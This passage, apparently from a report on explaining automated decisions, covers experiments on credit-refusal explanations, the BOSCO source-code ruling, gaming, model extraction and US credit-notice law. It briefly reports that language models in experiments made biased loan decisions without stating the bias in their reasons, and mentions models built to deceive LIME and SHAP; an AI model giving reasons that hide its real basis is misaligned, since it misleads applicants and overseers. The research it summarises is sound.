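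Two of the decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm counted a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it relied entirely on debt collection accounts and ignored the applicant's £180,000 income and low card use. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave participants one of four kinds of explanation. The table shows how many judged the decisions correctly.

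| Explanation | Wrong entry | Too much weight on one factor | Relevant facts ignored | All five decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data, with averages and sources | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% |
| Only the factors used, with their importance and direction | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% |
| The factors used, with importance, direction, averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% | 78% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 75% |

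Telling people which factors counted made them slightly better at spotting the wrong entry but worse at noticing that the algorithm's reasoning was poor. Adding the exact rule made them worse at detecting each of the three errors. Yet people who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt better informed. With the plain list of data, 72% were confident they could challenge a wrong decision, and the other explanations raised this by four to six points.

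Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether it had been applied correctly and stopped asking whether it made sense. Górski draws a similar distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. The result also complicates Rudin's argument for interpretable models, because the algorithm was a decision tree and participants saw a rule taken directly from it. An expert may find faults in a readable rule, but these participants became less likely to question it.

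The experiment provides less evidence about whether explanations are worth giving at all, since every group received one. The researchers also used their own predictions of missed payments to decide which refusals were wrong. Someone who believed that high earners deserve credit would have done well on the two hardest cases without understanding the algorithm.

Participants could easily find the wrong entry because they had the correct data and only had to check a short table. In a long credit file, knowing which entries affected the decision could help by much more than the two or three points found in the experiment.

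### From spotting a mistake to reversing it

Belton and colleagues write that little is known about how different explanations help consumers contest incorrect decisions. Their participants only had to choose an answer on a screen, whereas a real applicant has to complain, send evidence and wait. CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract went on for years.

An experiment on spotting errors cannot establish how well a right to contest works, because that also depends on how many people complain and how many complaints succeed. Suppose 100 people are refused because of a wrong entry, and 92 notice it. If a fifth of those complain and half of the complaints succeed (both rates are invented), about nine people get the decision reversed. A better explanation that lets 95 people notice the mistake adds less than one reversal. If the letter instead makes it easy to complain and the share who do so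 doubles, about 18 people get the decision reversed.

To find out whether explanations help applicants, a regulator would need lenders' records of how many people ask for an explanation, how many then contest the decision and how many win. These figures would be hard to interpret on their own. If lenders reverse 60% of contested refusals, their letters may be very clear, their original decisions may be poor, or only people with obvious cases may complain. Randomly sending applicants different versions of the letter would separate the effect of the explanation from the other two factors.

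The British experiment did not test whether explanations help people improve their position, and none of its four explanations was a counterfactual. In another experiment, described in the medical imaging review, 118 participants without medical expertise understood and trusted counterfactuals more than two other kinds of explanation and found them more satisfying. But the British participants felt more confident with the explanations that made their judgement worse, so satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit. A lender could follow applicants who received counterfactual explanations and count how many acted on them, reapplied and were approved.

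### Designs that worked better

Explanations may help more when people find out whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions that gave participants this feedback. With both feedback and explanations, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two, by 0.31.

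The positive result rests on only 24 measurements, and the true effect could be zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the experiments may explain the difference in results. The idea still makes sense, because a doctor who sees an explanation and later learns the diagnosis can work out which explanations tend to come with mistakes.

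Feedback doesn't always correct people, though. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians treated patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug. Regardless of their views on AI in general, most physicians gave these patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for these patients.

Useful feedback is also harder to get in lending than in medicine. A radiologist may see a biopsy result within weeks, but a loan officer can wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. She never learns whether someone she refused would have repaid. A bank could train her on old loans with known outcomes, but these leave out the applicants it turned away.

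Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The methods reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked them less. The credit experiment showed the same conflict between what people prefer and what helps them.

Explanations can also help if they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with AI help. Over-reliance fell when the explanation made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze unaided. Similarly, if a refusal letter names the phone company and gives the dates of the two unpaid bills, the applicant can check those details in a minute, but she has no way to check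 that card use contributed −0.18 to her score.

A bank could also divide the work, so that the model scores the application and the officer looks only for relevant facts that the model lacks, such as a long hospital stay. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, these showed a small gain that was not statistically significant.

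All these results come from simplified settings, so explanations may help more or less in real work. A hospital doctor can examine the patient or order another test, which Jabbour's web survey did not allow, but she may have less time and more interruptions. A loan officer knows her customers better than a participant knows an invented applicant, though she may have a target to meet. A bank can test whether explanations help its own officers by slipping files with known errors into their normal work, with and without explanations, and counting how many they catch. If it repeats the test every few months, it will also learn whether officers stop checking after a long run of correct recommendations.

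## How disclosure conflicts with trade secrets, privacy and security

A letter explaining why a lender refused a loan can help the borrower, but it can also help a rival lender, a fraudster or someone looking for other people's data. Companies and public authorities often cite these risks when they refuse to disclose more. The risk depends mostly on what they disclose and to whom. People who ask for "the algorithm" may want anything from a list of inputs to the complete program.

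### What a competitor could learn

A rival with the source code and weights (the numbers the model learned from past loans) of the bank's credit model could run an exact copy the same day. The code alone would help less, because it mostly shows how the bank trained the model, and anyone can download a tool like XGBoost for free. With a list of inputs, the rival would know which data to buy. That would help if the bank has found an unusual source, but not if the list consists of income, debts and missed payments. FICO has long told the public that payment history makes up about 35% of its standard score and amounts owed about 30%, and US lenders still buy the score.

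The reasons given to one applicant reveal the least to a rival, which learns only that high credit card use counted against one person and probably assumed that already. Trade secrecy is therefore a good argument for withholding a model's weights but a poor one for withholding reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that a company relying on trade secrecy in a GDPR case must still show the material to the authority or court. Interpretable models are harder to protect, since a few dozen letters giving applicants their exact points could reveal most of a scorecard.

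### The BOSCO ruling

In Spain, the dispute was over an entire government program, BOSCO, which checks whether low-income households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The electricity company enters an applicant's details into BOSCO, which is connected to tax and social security records and returns a green or red flag that the company must follow. BOSCO is far simpler than a neural network because it applies fixed legal criteria rather than learning from data, but it normally returns a red flag without reasons.

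Civio, a non-profit that monitors Spanish public authorities, had helped build a web page where people could check whether they qualified. Its answers did not always match the government's decisions, according to Techdirt's *Do Citizens Have A Right To See The Algorithms* (2019). The government had approved about 1.5 million households, while an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. The application process was also complicated, so faults in BOSCO can't account for the whole gap.

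In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the specification, test results and source code of the BOSCO program. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code. Civio reported that BOSCO wrongly refused widows and asked large families for consent that the law did not require, and it wanted to check the code for further errors.

The state made three main arguments:

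- It owned the copyright, and others could reuse the program without permission.
- Attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach records of income, disability or domestic violence.
- Nobody needed the code, because the criteria were in the law and a refused applicant could prove that she met them.

Two lower courts agreed with the state. They relied on a government report that even warned that intruders could mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024).

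Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, overturned both decisions in September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). It accepted that copyright protects the code. But copyright exists largely to let creators recover their investment, and this purpose is much weaker when a public authority writes a program to carry out its own legal duties. The court added that the state could reduce the remaining risk by making Civio sign a confidentiality undertaking or prohibiting other uses of the code.

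The state's own experts had written that releasing source code makes the security flaws of any application more serious. The court replied that if a risk common to all software were grounds for refusal, no one could ever obtain source code, and that the law requires authorities to weigh the interests in each case. The code contained no personal data, and the state had not adequately described the particular risks of releasing it. Openness can also improve security, because programmers take more care and outsiders find flaws earlier. The court pointed out that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

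The court also rejected the argument that the public criteria were enough. A description of what BOSCO is supposed to do cannot show whether the program does it, and a mistake in the code affects everyone in the same situation. An applicant's right to reasons doesn't solve this problem. Spain's data protection authority had already classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under the GDPR, so a widow who was refused could ask why, but the answer would not reveal whether the program treated all widows that way.

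The court said only that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, so the ruling does not create a general right to it. The court also relied on the facts that the state had written BOSCO itself and that no independent authority supervised such programs. A private supplier would have a stronger property claim, and a court in a country with an effective supervisor might rule differently. US courts have faced the problem with private suppliers in *Loomis* and the Houston teachers' case, both covered in the section on hiring, public benefits and criminal justice.

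Despite winning, Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025 and planned to have the judgment enforced in 2026. Galicia's regional government is refusing to release the model of an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers. It argues that it would lose its return on investment if the model were published, and it mentions security problems without specifying them, according to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026). Similar arguments failed in the BOSCO case, though a trained model may have more commercial value than a set of legal rules.

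Other courts may give security more weight. In July 2026 India's Supreme Court rejected on security grounds a request for public access to its case-management software, according to ThePrint's *SC junks plea seeking public access to study its free* (2026). That software does not decide who receives a benefit, so the public had less to gain from seeing it.

### Gaming and real improvement

Lenders also fear that applicants who know the rules will game them. Whether this does any harm depends on why an input predicts repayment. An applicant who pays down debt to get approved also becomes less likely to default, because they have more money left for the next instalment. Other inputs predict default without causing it. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Tobias Berg and colleagues found that customers of a German online shop who typed their name and address entirely in lower case were more than twice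 as likely to default. Applicants who learned this could start using capitals without becoming any more likely to repay.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. It approves 500, of whom 5% default, and refuses the other 500, of whom 15% would have defaulted. It then publishes its rule, and 300 of the refused applicants make the changes needed for approval. If the rule is based on their use of capital letters, they remain as risky as before. If it is based on debt, they pay some of it off, and their default rate falls to, say, 8%.

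| | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 500 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 300 people start using capital letters | 800 | 70 | 8.8% |
| 300 people pay down debt | 800 | 49 | 6.1% |

The capital-letter rule has lost much of its value. It also penalises the 200 people who never heard about it, although 170 of them would have repaid. When the rule is about debt, the default rate still rises a little, but the lender gains 276 customers who repay, and the applicants owe less. The lender could not have got this result by keeping the rule secret.

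The same input can improve with or without a real improvement in the applicant's finances. If an applicant pays off her credit card with a loan from a relative, and no credit agency records the loan, the debt figure in the model falls but she owes as much as before. The lender then has to verify what she owes, as it would verify a claimed salary.

Researchers call this problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In a simple version, an applicant with features x presents herself with features x′, which she chooses to maximise

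b × f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is 1 if the lender approves her and 0 if it doesn't, b is what the loan is worth to her, and c is the cost of the change. She changes her features whenever approval is worth more than the cost. A lender that expects this can raise its pass mark, for example from 600 to 620 if most people can add 20 points at little cost. But an honest applicant with 605 points then has to game her score too, or lose a loan she deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2019) shows that this burden can fall hardest on groups for whom changes are more expensive.

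Gaming also happens in practice. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could get social benefits. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), found that an unusual number of households began to score just on the eligible side of the cut-off at about the time the government gave the formula to local officials. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive and smaller where more people read newspapers. Public scrutiny therefore seems to have limited the manipulation. Officials who knew the formula appear to have done much of it, so keeping the formula from applicants would not have prevented it.

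A lender can keep applicants from gaming most of its model by disclosing the inputs they can improve only by becoming better borrowers, and by relying less on the rest. If an input stops predicting repayment once applicants know about it, the lender has a reason to keep it secret but also a reason not to use it, since an applicant can hardly contest a refusal based on, for example, how she types. Fraud detection is an exception, because telling a suspected fraudster which pattern of payments raised the alarm would help him avoid it next time. An honest customer who triggers the alarm mainly needs a quick way to prove who she is.

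### Leaked data and copied models

Models often fit the records they learned from more closely than other records. Someone who can query a model may therefore be able to guess whether a particular person was in its training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain illness, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis. Explanations can make guessing easier because they show how small changes to that person's record would change the model's output.

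*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick, 2021) measured how much explanations reveal about who was in a model's training data. Explanations calculated from the model's internal gradients, which show how sharply the output responds to each input, leaked a significant amount of this information. Methods that run the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, were more resistant. A notice that quotes the records of similar past applicants carries the most obvious risk, because it discloses their data directly.

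An outsider can also copy a model by collecting enough of its outputs. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues needed 1,150 queries to reproduce a decision tree trained on German credit data and hosted by an online service. Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. A linear model with 23 inputs has 24 unknown numbers (a weight for each input and a starting value), so finding them takes at least 24 exact scores. A single explanation that gives the exact effect of every input, together with the score, reveals all 24. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Milli and colleagues found that copying neural networks from gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each input, took orders of magnitude fewer queries than using predictions alone.

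In these experiments, the attacker can query the model freely and gets precise numbers back. A refused borrower gets one letter that gives the main reasons for the refusal in words. To collect 1,150 such letters, a rival would have to submit at least 1,150 false applications. A website that lets anyone enter invented details and returns an exact score with SHAP values creates a much higher risk. The bank can reduce that risk by rounding the numbers, leaving out other people's records and limiting how often each user can ask. It can also use differential privacy, which means training the model so that no single record has much influence on it, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

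### True reasons that hide discrimination

A lender can also withhold information while appearing to be open. Suppose its model marks down applicants for high card use and for living in certain districts, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Many refused applicants have both features, so the lender can truthfully mention only card use in their refusal letters. Removing ethnicity from the inputs doesn't prevent this, because other inputs can stand in for it, a point Nannini takes from Goodman and Flaxman.

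A company can do the same with an explanation of the whole model. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called this "fairwashing" in a 2019 paper. They started with models that treated groups unequally and searched for simple rule lists that closely matched the models' decisions but looked fairer. They didn't need to alter the models, whereas Slack and colleagues built models specifically to deceive LIME and SHAP.

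Someone has to compare groups to find the discrimination. Suppose 1,000 people from the majority and 1,000 from the minority apply, and 800 in each group would repay. Of those 800, the lender approves 720 in the majority (90%) but only 600 in the minority (75%). The 200 minority applicants who were refused but would have repaid may all have received accurate letters, but none of them could have discovered the gap, because each saw only her own file.

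The comparison has limits too. At the majority's refusal rate, the lender would have turned down 80 of those 200 people anyway, so the gap accounts for about 120 refusals, but nobody can tell from the totals which 120 they are. An applicant who wants her own decision reversed still needs reasons. An auditor can help by changing only the district in her file and running the model again to see whether the decision changes.

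In practice, an auditor also has to estimate how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, or compare applicants with similar finances. She also needs to know each applicant's group, which creates a conflict with privacy. A bank that never records ethnicity protects its customers from misuse of that data but makes ethnic discrimination harder to detect. The AI Act allows the use of such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards.

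### Limiting who sees what

Most of these conflicts become easier to manage if the sensitive material goes only to people who need it.

| Remedy | Helps most with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential review by a court or regulator | Trade secrets and other people's data | It is slow, and the applicant must trust a check she can't see |
| Different information for different audiences | Trade secrets and gaming | The public version may leave out too much |
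| Access for vetted auditors | Hidden discrimination and coding errors | A company may choose a friendly auditor or restrict the work |
| Limits on repeated queries | Copied models and leaked training data | They also stop independent researchers |

Confidential review only works if the reviewer understands the system. Nannini cites warnings that transparency rights may achieve little if regulators lack the expertise to examine complex models. Under the AI Act, a national authority can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to check compliance and has already tried testing and reading the documentation, or found them insufficient. It must then keep the code confidential. These limits protect suppliers, but the BOSCO judgment suggests that documentation can look complete while the code departs from it, so authorities should be ready to find documentation insufficient.

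Giving different audiences different versions of a disclosure can fail in the same way. Civio already had a functional description of BOSCO and a set of test cases, and the court held that these were not enough. Under a confidentiality undertaking like the one the court suggested, Civio could presumably still report an error without publishing the surrounding code.

Companies can also disclose information to vetted auditors, rather than only to the regulator or the public. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only submit queries miss problems they could find with access to a model's internals and documentation. They also argue that legal, physical and technical safeguards can keep the risk of leaks low. For example, an auditor examining a bank's model could work on the bank's premises and take away only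 her results. Her independence depends partly on who chooses and pays her, and on whether the bank can stop her from publishing her findings.

Query limits that protect a model from being copied can also obstruct audits. A borrower may need three or four answers about her own file, while an auditor comparing thousands of matched applications makes queries that are hard for the bank's security software to distinguish from an attempt to copy the model. The bank can apply a strict limit to the public and exempt auditors who have identified themselves and signed an undertaking. Journalists and researchers without that status would still be subject to the limit, which is a reason to let a regulator grant the exemption rather than the bank.

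## Requirements in credit and insurance

The oldest of today's explanation duties applies to credit. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1977, when loan officers still made many of these decisions by hand. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds, and added a right to "specific reasons", now in the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*.

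The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted rejected applicants to learn what to improve and be able to correct mistakes. A duty to explain suited credit because lenders judged most applicants on the same few facts and got many of them from outside agencies, whose files contain errors.

*Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a ruling by the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court that quotes the committee's report, concerned a lender's poor explanation for refusing credit. Terry Fischl, who had two sales jobs, applied for $12,000 to buy a BMW. General Motors' finance company, GMAC, refused in a form letter that gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". Its credit supervisor's actual reasons were that Fischl's credit history was too short and that he had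 never kept up monthly payments as large as these. GMAC had also used a credit report that wrongly listed one of his current jobs as a past one, but it marked the letter's section on outside sources as inapplicable.

A bank soon lent Fischl the money at a lower rate. The court still ruled that GMAC had broken the law, because he could not use the letter to improve his application, correct his file or guard against discrimination. GMAC's more detailed explanation by telephone came too late to make up for the letter.

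### Who gets a notice

The notice of reasons is called an adverse action notice. A lender must give one if it refuses or withdraws credit, worsens the terms of an existing account, or refuses to lend roughly the amount requested or on roughly the requested terms. If an applicant asks for $10,000 and accepts an offer of $6,000, the lender doesn't have to explain why it didn't offer the full amount. It also doesn't have to explain why it refused more credit on an account that the borrower is behind on.

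The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has administered since 2011. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. The lender can include its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender must provide them within 30 days. An applicant who asks on the last day could wait about four months after applying to learn the reasons.

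Lenders that handled 150 or fewer applications in the previous year can give the whole notice orally. Businesses with revenue up to $1 million have nearly the same rights as consumers, and larger ones must ask for the reasons in writing. US law therefore covers a self-employed person's business loan, but the EU's new consumer credit right does not.

The duty also applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Nobody has to work out how heavily the loan officer relied on the score, as the GDPR would require. The method only determines where the reasons must come from. If the applicant failed on the score, the lender must give factors from the score. If she passed but a loan officer then refused her, the lender must give reasons from the facts the officer reviewed. If her score fell in a grey area and an officer then refused her, the lender must give reasons from both.

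### What counts as a specific reason

The lender must give the principal reasons, which must describe the factors it actually considered. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, sets no number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The table applies the rule and its commentary to typical statements.

| Statement in the letter | Acceptable? |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our internal standards" | No |
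| "You did not reach our qualifying score" | No |
| "We obtained a credit report" | No, because it gives the source and not the reason |
| "Insufficient credit references", from a lender that counts only bank references | No, it should be "insufficient bank references" |
| "Length of residence" | Yes, if the lender scored it |
| "Age of automobile" | Yes, if the lender scored it, even if its relevance is unclear |

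One weakness of the US rule is that a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. The CJEU requires much more in Europe, where a company must explain the procedure and principles it applied to a person's data. A strength of the US rule is that a lender can't omit a principal reason because it looks odd or embarrassing. Suppose a model marks an applicant down for her card use and her district. If both were principal reasons, a letter that mentioned only her card use would break the rule.

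Many lenders use a checklist from the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One of its sample forms lists 23 common reasons, such as "Bankruptcy" and "Length of employment", and has a space for others. A lender that uses the forms properly has a safe harbour, but the appendix warns lenders not to tick the nearest reason when the real one isn't listed. GMAC lost its case partly because it had relied on similar wording in an earlier version of the checklist.

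The risk is greater with complex models, which often use inputs that nobody considered when the forms were written. If a lender's model counts how often an applicant overdraws her account in the week before payday, none of the 23 reasons describes that. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" would sound plausible, but she would end up checking the wrong figures.

### From a score to a letter

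The commentary allows a lender to choose reasons from a score in two ways. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

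The woman in the scorecard example had 585 points and needed 600. Measuring her shortfall from the maximum on each factor, as that example did, is neither of the two named methods. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
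| Account age | 25 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 20 |
| Payment record | 80 | 70 | None | 90 | 10 |
| Debt against income | 40 | 35 | None | 30 | None |

If the lender compares her with all applicants, it gives her three reasons for the refusal, including her payment record. If it compares her with people who only just passed, it gives two and omits her payment record, because theirs are worse. Suppose she lost the 30 points for payment record only because a previous tenant's unpaid phone bills were mistakenly attributed to her. Without that mistake, she would have had 615 points and received the loan. The lender could follow an accepted method and still send her a letter that doesn't mention the factor containing the mistake. She could find the mistake by ordering her credit report, which is free for 60 days after a refusal based on it, but the letter would give her no reason to check her payment record.

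These methods assume that each factor has its own points. SHAP extends them to other models. For a scorecard or any other additive model, SHAP gives factor i the share

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ in the reference group

Here fᵢ(xᵢ) is the points the applicant earned for that factor. If the reference group is people just above the pass mark, her share for utilisation is 20 − 45 = −25, the same as the shortfall in the table. A lender with an additive model can therefore use SHAP and get the same reasons as under the commentary.

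A model whose inputs interact has no separate points to compare, and the commentary does not explain how to divide a combined effect, so it is hard to say what "substantially similar" results would be. US letters may also leave out how a factor counted, which makes a known problem with SHAP worse. In the earlier SHAP example, a letter could list "income" without explanation, even though the applicant earned more than average.

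### Two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. Circular 2022-03 concerned lenders that cannot explain their own algorithms. The CFPB's position was that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague notice by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the CFPB said that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons did not accurately or specifically identify the real ones (CFPB, 2023).

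The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* list confirms, along with 65 other documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it explained that it now wanted guidance only when it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

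Withdrawing the circulars did not change lenders' legal duties because, according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*, circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The right to reasons is in the statute, and the requirement to name the factors actually scored is in the official commentary. The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B before the CFPB existed, said in 1983 that the same principle applied to human judgement and credit scoring. The warning about ticking the nearest reason remains in the appendix to the rule.

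The withdrawal has more effect on how much detail a lender must give. Circular 2023-03 suggested that a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of her spending might have to identify the specific behaviour, and that "purchasing history" would probably be too general. The commentary has no equivalent example and allows lenders to leave out how a factor affected the decision. An applicant who wanted that level of detail would now have to persuade a court to require it, perhaps by citing *Fischl*.

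Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, responded to the withdrawal by pointing out that companies that break the law still risk private lawsuits. A borrower can sue without the CFPB and claim for lost money, damage to her credit reputation and distress, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case. State attorneys general and other federal agencies also enforce consumer finance law. But a lawsuit is a lot of trouble over one refused loan, and with the CFPB doing less, fewer vague refusal letters are likely to be challenged.

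### Discrimination without the effects test

In April 2026, the CFPB made a much larger change by removing the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, in the rule since 1977, a lender could be liable for a practice that disadvantaged a protected group, even without intending to discriminate.

In the earlier example of hidden discrimination, a lender marked people down for living in certain districts and approved 90% of creditworthy majority applicants but only 75% of minority ones. Under the old test, the lender had to show that using the district met a legitimate business need. It could still lose if another model met that need equally well with a smaller gap between the groups. This gave lenders a strong incentive to look for alternatives, because there are often many models that predict about equally well, and some of them treat groups more evenly.

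Under the new wording, quoted in the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the Act prohibits neutral criteria only if they stand in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The gap of 15 percentage points is no longer enough to prove a violation. Someone would have to show why the lender put the district into its model.

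The CFPB argues that the statute's text covers only intentional discrimination. It adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a non-profit, and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026 to have the rule struck down. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that:

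- the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, the same words that the Supreme Court relied on when it recognised the effects test in employment law in 1971;
- Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination;
- the CFPB did not properly weigh the costs and allowed only 32 days for comments.

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to block the rule temporarily, and it took effect on 21 July 2026. Their argument from the rejected bills is weaker than their argument from wording, because Congress can reject a bill for many reasons. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a court hearing an individual borrower's case could also decide that the Act still includes the effects test.

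Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test models for discrimination and say they have lost work because lenders now want less testing. They have a financial interest in the case, but their claim is plausible, because a lender that no longer expects federal liability for a gap has less reason to measure it.

The rule does not change the requirement for adverse action notices, but it makes the notices more important. The Fifth Circuit established in *Jochum v. Pico Credit Corporation of Westbank* (1984) that a borrower can enforce her right to reasons without alleging discrimination. A couple had work done on their home after hearing that their loan was approved, then learned from the builder that it was not. The lack of written reasons was enough for a claim.

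A borrower who suspects discrimination may now get her first clue to a hidden stand-in for race from the letter. If it names her district, she or her lawyer can ask why the lender used it. But she cannot learn from any letter about the 15-point gap or the lender's intentions, which she would need internal documents to prove. The Senate committee expected explanations to support the ban on discrimination, but explanations are poorly suited to replacing the group comparisons that the effects test encouraged.

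Those comparisons still matter in some federal cases because the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured by homes, allows claims based on disparate impact. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers have to rely mainly on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may violate state law.

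### Massachusetts and Earnest

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used an algorithm to help decide applications. The attorney general alleged that the model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. The state also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and gave inaccurate reasons for refusals.

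The settlement required Earnest to adopt written rules for its use of AI and to test its models for unfair outcomes. No court examined the allegations, so the case set no precedent. It still shows why accurate letters matter, because a borrower could not have guessed from her credit file that her college counted against her.

### What bank supervisors expect

Banks must also satisfy their supervisors, who are more concerned with whether a model works than with the explanation a rejected applicant receives. In the US, the main document from 2011 was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management (the governance, validation and monitoring of models). The Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which it issued jointly with the two other main federal bank regulators.

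SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. A small bank that buys its credit model may therefore have little supervisory guidance on checking it, but if it handles more than 150 applications a year, it has the same duty as a large bank to give written reasons.

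The guidance relies mostly on testing. It advises banks to validate a model before using it, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, keep monitoring it, and have it examined by experts with enough independence and influence to get it changed. Explanation is relevant when validators check whether a model is soundly designed. They can evaluate the theory behind some models, but for others the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. It does not define these measures or require any particular level of interpretability.

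SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Under this definition, a credit model that predicts defaults well but unfairly rejects one group might look low-risk, unless the bank counts the cost of lawsuits. So the guidance can't fill the gap left by the effects test.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, such as systems that write text or carry out tasks on their own, because the technology is new and changing quickly. The regulators leave banks to decide on suitable controls. Regulation B has no such exception, so if a bank let a language model decide on loans, its letters would still have to describe the factors actually considered. In experiments, however, such models have made biased loan decisions without mentioning the bias in their stated reasons.

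Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, has taken a broader approach in Guideline E-23, which it published in final form in September 2025 and which applies from 1 May 2027. The guideline covers federally regulated banks and insurers of every size, in proportion to their risks. It explicitly includes models that use AI and machine learning, and does not exclude generative systems. It addresses operational and reputational harm as well as financial loss. Institutions must consider explainability, among other matters, but E-23 does not ban complex models or prescribe an explanation method. It also does not give refused borrowers a right to reasons, because its purpose is to keep institutions sound.

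A vendor's secrecy can make it harder to comply with any of these rules. Under SR 26-2, a bank may buy a model without ever seeing its code or data, but should still understand the design and check that the model remains accurate. If the bank must also give refused applicants written reasons, it needs to know the factors behind each score, and its purchase contract should require the vendor to supply them.

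### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA, the German credit agency that refused to tell OQ which factors had determined her score, introduced a simpler score in 2026 after losing at the CJEU. The new score uses 12 criteria, including payment defaults, recent credit enquiries, the age of a person's oldest credit card and the time spent at the current address. Scores run from 100 to 999, and people can see how many points they received for each criterion.

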